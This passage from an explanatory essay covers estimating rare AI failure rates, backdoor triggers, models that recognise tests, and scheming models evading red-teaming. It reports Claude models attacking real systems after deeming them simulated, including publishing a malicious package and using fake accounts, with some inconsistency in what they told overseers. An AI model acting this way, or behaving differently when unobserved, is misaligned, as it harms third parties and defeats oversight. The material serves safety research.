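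A developer deciding whether to release a model that could cause a disaster might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate the risk, while one with limited staff to investigate thousands of possible failures might prefer the new method. Importance sampling had a different weakness, which was that it often returned zero for the rarest events. Wu and Hilton's formula gives an estimate of zero an infinite loss, so they adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

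Parulekar and Liu used the same small transformers and single-token events as Wu and Hilton. They warn that their method estimates risk and does not certify safety. The method relies on a fitted model of normal activations, and it can reach activations that no actual text would produce.

### Competing with sampling

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without an example of one. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the estimates wouldn't have to be accurate to expose a deceptively aligned model. Such a model would sometimes mistake a test for real use, however rarely, while a benign model would almost never arrive at a catastrophic plan by accident. If the true rates were one in 10¹² for the deceptive model and one in 10⁴⁰ for the benign one, an estimate wrong by a factor of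 a billion would still tell them apart.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows how an estimate could get that far beyond the data. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three conditions hold at once, each has a chance of one in a million, and the three are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

A tester would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see a catastrophe, but one who understood the structure could measure each condition separately with about three million samples in total. Three million is a bare minimum, because each condition would appear only about once in a million samples.

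A trained network's structure will usually be far more complicated than this, and ARC doesn't expect people to be able to understand it. Instead, an algorithm would receive a formal explanation of the network, which could be as long and as unreadable as the weights. ARC's central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that for every network design there is an estimator, and for every setting of the weights there is an explanation not much longer than the weights themselves, such that for every tolerance ε the estimator

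1. takes no more time than about 1/ε² runs of the network,
2. has an average squared error no greater than that of 1/ε² random samples, and
3. is mechanistic.

When ε is 0.01, the estimator must be as fast and as accurate as taking 10,000 random samples. The second condition averages over randomly chosen versions of the question, because otherwise the explanation could just contain the answer.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but roughly, a mechanistic estimate may never rely on the assumption that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. For example, a network might have about a million possible inputs and an initial estimate of 0 for its average output. If the network outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs, ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator raises the estimate only to 100 in a million, unless the explanation gives a reason to expect 1 on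 other inputs. This approach suits latent divergence well because the observed cases there are a poor guide to the rest.

The principle only requires a method to match sampling, because some networks are essentially random and have no structure to exploit. ARC hopes that a method able to match sampling on every network would do far better on trained ones, which have a lot of structure. A practical version would also have to find the explanation, which ARC conjectures would take no longer than training the network.

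The best result so far is for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate how the distribution of inputs changes from layer to layer without running any inputs through the network. For example, if a neuron adds three times one input to four times another, and the inputs are independent standard normal variables, its value has a standard deviation of √(9 + 16) = 5. The chance that it exceeds 20, or four standard deviations, is therefore about three in 100,000. After a layer's nonlinear step, the values are no longer normally distributed, so the method also tracks a series of corrections called cumulants.

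On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method was sometimes more than 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage grew as the event became rarer. This is good evidence that the principle holds for one family of networks, but those networks were untrained and so could not contain a trigger. The Alignment Research Center has since opened a public contest to improve on its estimates for random networks.

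### Doubts about triggers chosen to be hard to find

Multiplying probabilities makes these estimates powerful, but the result can be badly wrong if the conditions are correlated. Suppose one invoice in a hundred is very large and the approver is away for one in a hundred. If the two were independent, the chance of both together would be one in 10,000. But if very large invoices always fell due while the approver was on leave, the chance would be one in a hundred. Analyzing the agent's weights would not reveal this correlation, because it comes from the company's calendar.

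*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 update on ARC's plans, accepts that testers will have to learn such patterns from data. It argues that this is safe because nothing has shaped the world to look good to a model's developers, as training may have shaped the model. But when two conditions are both rare, ordinary data contain few cases that show whether they occur together.

A model could also fail on a trigger that its testers can't write. The version of *Competing with sampling* posted on a discussion forum mentions a model that acts catastrophically when it is given the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. The model can check the factors by multiplying them. Testers who can't factor the number could include random guesses in their input distribution, but each guess would have less than a one in 10³⁰⁰ chance of being right. Even a correct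 estimate of the risk would be so small that training the model to reduce it would have no noticeable effect.

ARC's answer is to allow distributions that nobody can sample from, such as "prompts that contain the correct factors". An estimator might be able to analyze such prompts without producing one. ARC's published results cover much simpler distributions, such as normally distributed random numbers.

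Obfuscation is a more general obstacle. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that if someone scrambled a model's weights as thoroughly as cryptographers think possible, analysing the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to record each piece of structure as it forms during training. ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of using structure to improve an estimate, and the update says that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign. The plan also requires access to the training process, which a company that downloads a finished model doesn't have.

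### Would an estimate register the invoice agent's trigger?

A safe and a faulty invoice agent could behave differently only on invoices that contain the trigger, like the pair in Srivastava's proof. If none of the test invoices contains it, an estimation method can expose the faulty agent only when something in the method's calculation differs between the two agents.

A forecast based on the highest elicitation probabilities is the same for the faulty agent and the sound one. Both have the same probability of a wrong payment on every test invoice, so their ten highest scores and the line fitted through them are identical. If the forecast for the highest probability among a million invoices is 0.1%, it is 0.1% for both agents, although the faulty one would pay one of those invoices wrongly almost every time. Extrapolation works when risk rises smoothly from ordinary queries to the worst ones,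 but a sharp trigger makes the risk jump.

Importance sampling and path extrapolation estimate what the original model does with a particular prompt. On an ordinary invoice, the faulty agent is as safe as the other agent, so even a perfect estimate would be the same for both. On an invoice with the trigger, the tester wouldn't need either method, because a few ordinary runs would show the wrong payment. Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying their method to a whole red-teaming process, which would include the search for prompts. But the less safe copy would probably fail on many prompts without the trigger, and the extrapolated line would then describe those failures.

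These methods could still expose a trigger that isn't perfectly sharp. For example, some of the sleeper agents Goodfire examined occasionally produced their payload without the trigger. A tester who knew what payload to look for could measure its probability with far fewer samples, and a rate well above a clean model's would be a reason for suspicion.

Importance sampling over inputs has a better chance, because it searches for the trigger. It can succeed if part of the trigger makes the payload slightly more likely, as fragments of planted triggers often do. If only the complete trigger has any effect, gradients can't guide the search. Even when they can, the search may find something other than the trigger, as when gradient searches on backdoored language models found jailbreaks instead.

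The methods that extrapolate from final activations can't detect a trigger that is missing from their samples. They use only the activations recorded just before the output and the last step that turns those activations into tokens, while the circuit that recognises a trigger usually sits in earlier layers. If the two agents produce the same final activations on every sampled invoice and share that last step, the methods give both agents the same estimate.

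The mechanistic estimator ARC wants would use all the weights, so its calculation could differ between the agents. If it showed that the wrong payment depends on one feature for a very large sum and another for an absent approver, each active one time in a thousand, it could multiply the two rates and estimate one in a million before any invoice had triggered the failure. With accurate information about year-end invoices, including how often the two conditions occur together, it could also arrive at 2%. Nobody has built such an estimator for a trained language model.

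## What do tests show about a model that can recognise a test?

Testing can miss a rare trigger because few test cases happen to contain it. If the trigger is instead the absence of any sign of a test, tests that the model can recognise never contain it, so the divergence doesn't appear before release and may appear constantly afterwards. Running more tests of the same kind only adds cases where the model behaves well.

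The trigger rate ε is then the share of tests that the model mistakes for real use. If the model mistook one test in fifty, and always acted on the mistake, about 150 independent tests would give a 95% chance of catching it. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If 10,000 test invoices all come from "Test Supplier Ltd", a model that recognises one of them as a test will probably recognise the rest.

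### Models that behave alike under a test

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls the question of whether tests can identify a model's objective the *alignment verifiability* problem. Any test E can produce only a finite set H_E of histories, or sequences of inputs and answers. Let π_θ(a | h, z) be the probability that a model with objective θ takes action a after history h, having also noticed a cue z about whether it is in a test. The main theorem makes three assumptions:

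1. The tester sees behaviour only on the histories in H_E.
2. A model's behaviour may depend on z.
3. Two objectives exist that produce the same behaviour on everything in H_E and different behaviour elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, the tester cannot tell the two models apart. Every test record is equally likely from either model, because its probability depends on how the tester chooses inputs and how the model responds, and both are the same for the two models. Passing the test shows that a model belongs to a class of models that behave alike under that test, but not which model in the class it is.

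This result is weaker than it may sound, because the third assumption contains nearly all of the conclusion. The proof hardly depends on the second, and the same argument would apply to a pocket calculator checked on a finite list of sums. Unlike Srivastava's bounds, the theorem does not quantify the tester's error. Santos-Grueiro calls the theorem conditional and does not claim that good behaviour implies deception. Evaluation awareness makes the third assumption more plausible, since a model that notices the cue can satisfy it with one simple rule.

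The paper illustrates this with a decision process in which the tester examines only some of the possible states. One agent follows the safety rules in every state. The other follows them when a cue, such as a standard opening to the prompt, shows that the state is being tested, and otherwise pursues a different objective. Even a tester who could see every reward in the tested states would get the same records from both agents.

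Santos-Grueiro simulated a version of this on a ten-by-ten grid with a bridge over lava. Blue guardrails always lined the bridge in the test layouts, but only half the time in deployment. A robust agent avoided the lava everywhere, while a conditional agent took a risky shortcut when it saw few guardrails. Over 100,000 test episodes, the robust agent failed 0.009% of the time and the conditional agent 0.008%. In deployment, the robust agent failed 0.024% of the time and the conditional agent 48.4%, so the conditional agent must have failed in nearly every layout without guardrails.

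A third kind of agent in the example relies on the guardrails to find its way and gets lost without them. It has no rival objective, but it could look just as good in the test. The tester could easily have told all of these agents from the robust one by removing some guardrails. Outside a toy world, it is hard to know which feature of a test plays the role of the guardrails.

Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) on roughly 1,500 examples to write the label REFUSE when the system prompt announced an evaluation and COMPLY when it announced deployment. On new requests, with the original wording of the announcements, the model chose the right label every time.

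The model did badly when Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements. In 2,880 cases, half meant to signal a test and half deployment, it produced a valid label only a third of the time. Nearly all of those labels were REFUSE, including 501 of the 502 it gave for prompts meant to signal deployment. The model had learned to recognise particular wording, much as a backdoored model does, rather than tests in general.

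Santos-Grueiro argues that a preference for simplicity would not rule out conditional behaviour, because the model was so easy to train to behave conditionally. The experiment shows that a model can learn the condition from little data. But the training examples rewarded the condition directly, so the experiment gives no evidence about whether ordinary training would favour conditional behaviour.

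### How much a test gives away

A model can behave differently in tests only to the extent that it can tell them from real use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, turns this into a bound:

|R_E − R_D| ≤ B · √(2·I)

R_E and R_D are the average losses in testing and deployment, and B is the largest possible loss. The leakage, I, measures how much can be learned from the input about whether it comes from a test. If testing and deployment are equally likely, I ranges from 0, when the input gives no clue, to about 0.69, when it is always enough to tell which one it comes from.

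Suppose a model sees a single cue and behaves badly whenever the cue indicates deployment. The table shows how much more often it would misbehave in deployment than in tests, and the largest gap the bound allows.

| How often the cue is right | Leakage | Actual gap | Gap the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 60% | 0.02 | 20 points | 20 points |
| 90% | 0.37 | 80 points | 86 points |
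| 95% | 0.49 | 90 points | 99 points |

Once the leakage reaches 0.5, the bound allows any gap. It is also hard to use for rare harms, because to guarantee a gap of at most one in 1,000, a developer would have to show that the cue was right at most about 50.05% of the time.

The bound assumes that an action does the same harm in a test as in deployment. It also counts innocent differences between the two as leakage. For example, December invoices look different from test invoices, and even a sound agent would have to hold more of them.

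Current models can recognise tests well enough that they could behave much worse in real use than in tests. Even at the lowest score in *EvalDetectBench*, 0.76, a model that acted on its guesses about whether it was being tested could misbehave at least 30 percentage points more often in real use, and at the highest score, 0.89, at least 50 points more often. Needham and colleagues, whose work Santos-Grueiro cites, found that models still did clearly better than chance at recognising tests after testers had removed the explicit markers.

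One response is to make the model less able to use the cue. Santos-Grueiro trained a probe to read the cue from the model's last layer. At the same time, he trained the model to do its task and make the probe fail. The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each had a planted habit that depended on a cue: agreeing with a user who believed the Earth is flat, writing insecure code in a certain year, or revealing a secret in debug mode.

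The training could suppress all three habits without measurable harm to performance on the task, but the probe's accuracy did not reliably show when a habit was gone. In the flat-Earth case with Qwen, the probe's accuracy fell to chance at about half the maximum training pressure, yet the model kept agreeing with the user until the pressure was close to its maximum. In the insecure-code case, the habit disappeared while the probe could still detect the year. In some runs, a habit disappeared and then returned as the pressure increased.

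These are small diagnostic experiments that checked each habit on one fixed prompt. None of the cues was an actual sign of testing. The method also needs examples labelled with the cue, so a developer would have to know which cues reveal a test.

### Claude models that took the real internet for a simulation

People usually worry that a model that recognises tests might behave better in them. In 2026, several Claude models instead caused harm after mistaking real internet access for part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, all during "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a secret. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. As is usual in such exercises, they ran without the cybersecurity safeguards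 of released models.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, downloading user records and changing some. An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system after its own target had shut down. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but a fault prevented it from stopping. It later broke into a third party's machine.

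Mythos 5 and the research model repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Anthropic tested whether they could have recognised that it was real by showing separate copies of each model the same evidence, one piece at a time. The copies of Mythos 5 judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly said it was dealing with real systems at only about 1% of its steps. For the research model, during the period when it was weighing up the question, the figures were 66% and 31%. A model's score at recognising tests from isolated transcripts may therefore be a poor predictor of what it will conclude during a long task.

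Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, meaning the models read the evidence in whatever way let them continue. In July it said the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

To test how much the belief mattered, Anthropic edited the transcripts and let the models continue from there. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI plan, it said the target might be real in about 11% of runs, which rose to 88% when Anthropic added stronger signs of a real system. It went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without those signs. It dropped that route only when a line of output explicitly identified the host as live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

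The research model's behaviour depended more on whether it thought the setting was real. In the original run, it stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name. When Anthropic reran the episode from that point, the model stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of reruns. It always stopped when its reasoning began with a statement that the setting was real, and never when its reasoning began with a statement that the setting was simulated.

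Opus 4.7 already treated its target as real but acted as if it had permission. A record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference to how often the model engaged with the site. A banner saying access was not permitted cut the rate from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero.

So the models did not share one hidden rule to "behave badly in a simulation". Correcting the belief changed what the research model did. Mythos 5 mostly continued as before until the correction was unambiguous, and Opus 4.7 needed correcting about something else.

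Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight in the four cases, and no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. Mythos 5 was somewhat inconsistent in what it told people. It admitted possible real-world harm in 27% of answers when a question came as a private note that operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic says this effect is not large. Using tools that read the model's internals, it found only weak evidence that the model privately doubted its own account.

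Anthropic could not find a single cause. One suggestion is that models train largely in simulations and so may lean towards assuming they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of its reinforcement-learning episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that the website or application was fake, which was true. Its actions there could not hurt anyone outside the simulation, so the habit did no harm until the model mistook a real system for another exercise.

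### When the simulation really is one

Anthropic's audits before release had not indicated behaviour this severe. Anthropic has since built a simulated exercise that cannot be solved within the rules, to see which models would break them. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

In every harmful run, the model had concluded that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided the people were bots or actors. The two newer models acted harmfully only after saying that the environment was simulated.

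They were correct, which makes the results hard to interpret. A model that would never harm a real person might reasonably do harm in a game, in which case the 33% overstates the danger. But the original incidents show that a model can also mistake real systems for a game, and then its distinction between games and reality doesn't protect anyone.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in July 2026. This time the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, but that no real-world harm resulted. UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations,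 spread across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. The September finding of no concealment does not cover this case.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, though less prominently. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation. That seems right for Mythos 5,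 because its actions depended little on what it said about the setting.

Newer models may get better results because they have learned to be more careful, or because they are better at noticing that they are being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this. Anthropic has some evidence for the first explanation. When it gave a partly trained version of Mythos 5 a wider range of exercises that rewarded stopping at a legitimate obstacle, the average severity of biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale. The released version, trained from the same starting point without the wider range of exercises, scored about 4.1. But Anthropic measured this in simulations too, which the models may have recognised as tests.

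### Is a clean red-teaming record evidence of good faith?

The Claude incidents involved models that pursued their assigned tasks too hard. A *scheming* model, one that deliberately tries to get round its developers' safety measures, would be harder to test. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* considers a developer who searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, finds nothing alarming and wants to conclude that the model is not scheming.

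Suppose a developer starts with a 20% suspicion that the model is scheming, and wants a test that blocks 95% of schemers and only 10% of honest models. An honest model would then be 18 times as likely to pass as a schemer (0.90/0.05), which Redwood Research rounds to 20. Redwood thinks the evidence from red-teaming might realistically reach a factor of two.

| How much likelier a pass is from an honest model | Suspicion after a pass |
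|---|---|
| 2 times | 11% |
| 9 times | 2.7% |
| 20 times | 1.2% |

The middle row describes a method that gives the right answer 90% of the time for both kinds of model. Even this method falls short of the target, so the developer would need to be confident that it had no plausible way to fail. Repeating a weak test does not provide that confidence, because a model that recognises one test is likely to recognise the others. Five tests with a factor of two each would give a combined factor of 32 only if they were independent.

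Searching harder also makes the results difficult to interpret, because almost any model will misbehave under enough pressure. The developer can't be sure that a search that finds nothing would have exposed a schemer, and any misbehaviour that does turn up may only mean that a strange input confused the model. Honest models also make odd mistakes, and nobody knows how many to expect from a particular one. The developer then has to judge the results while having a strong interest in releasing the model.

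Redwood Research accepts that red-teaming could produce strong evidence that a model *is* scheming, and Anthropic's blind audit did expose three models that sabotaged work, though nobody had trained them to hide it. The Claude incidents support the worry about ambiguous results. Mythos 5 did things that would look like scheming in a short summary, and it took weeks of analysis to argue that they were something else.

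The factor of two is a judgement, since nobody has a set of real schemers to measure it on. It also applies only to schemers. The invoice agent's behaviour doesn't depend on whether it is being tested, so a clean record on the right invoices would be good evidence about it.

### Tests built from real use

Much of the argument depends on tests being artificial. Redwood Research itself notes that red-teaming throughout deployment makes it easier to invent realistic inputs. A developer can also build tests from records of real use, by removing the old model's last action and asking a new model what it would do instead. For the invoice agent, the developer would replay last December's invoices along with the staff calendar. These records already contain the combination of a very large sum and an absent approver, so no tester has to think of it.

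Testers can also make an invented situation more realistic by adding real material to it. Kissane and colleagues did this with Petri, although its tests were still far from fully realistic. UK AISI has built a tool on top of Petri that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company.

Anthropic's follow-up to its incidents suggests what replay can add. Anthropic took three of the real transcripts, stopped each just before a harmful step and asked other models for the next action. The table shows approximately how often each model avoided the harmful step.

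| Transcript | Model that produced it | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious PyPI package | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Unrelated systems near the target | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Real company with a similar name | 17% | 48% | 82% |

The two newer models took harmful actions at similar rates in the simulated exercise, in 31% and 33% of runs. On the real transcripts, Opus 5 was perfect in one case and no better than the original model in another, while Mythos 5.1 held back most of the time in all three cases. A developer who looked only at the simulated averages would miss this important difference.

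Models did not always treat the setting as real, even when the text was real. Nearly every model recognised the real company in the third transcript. On the other two, where the earlier model had already called the internet simulated, Mythos 5.1 said the systems were real in about 65% and 79% of answers, and most other models did so less often. Anthropic also cautions that the new models chose only one step in continuing another model's actions. They might never have got into those situations themselves.

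Longer replays are harder to keep realistic because once the new model does something different, the record no longer shows what would have happened next, and testers have to make up the replies. Anthropic had another Claude model write them in its longer reruns, which may again give the tested model clues that the situation is artificial. Old records also leave out situations that have not happened yet, and companies may not be free to reuse their customers' data.

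Replay changes which cases a developer tests, but finding a fault that is rare even in real use will still take a great many cases.
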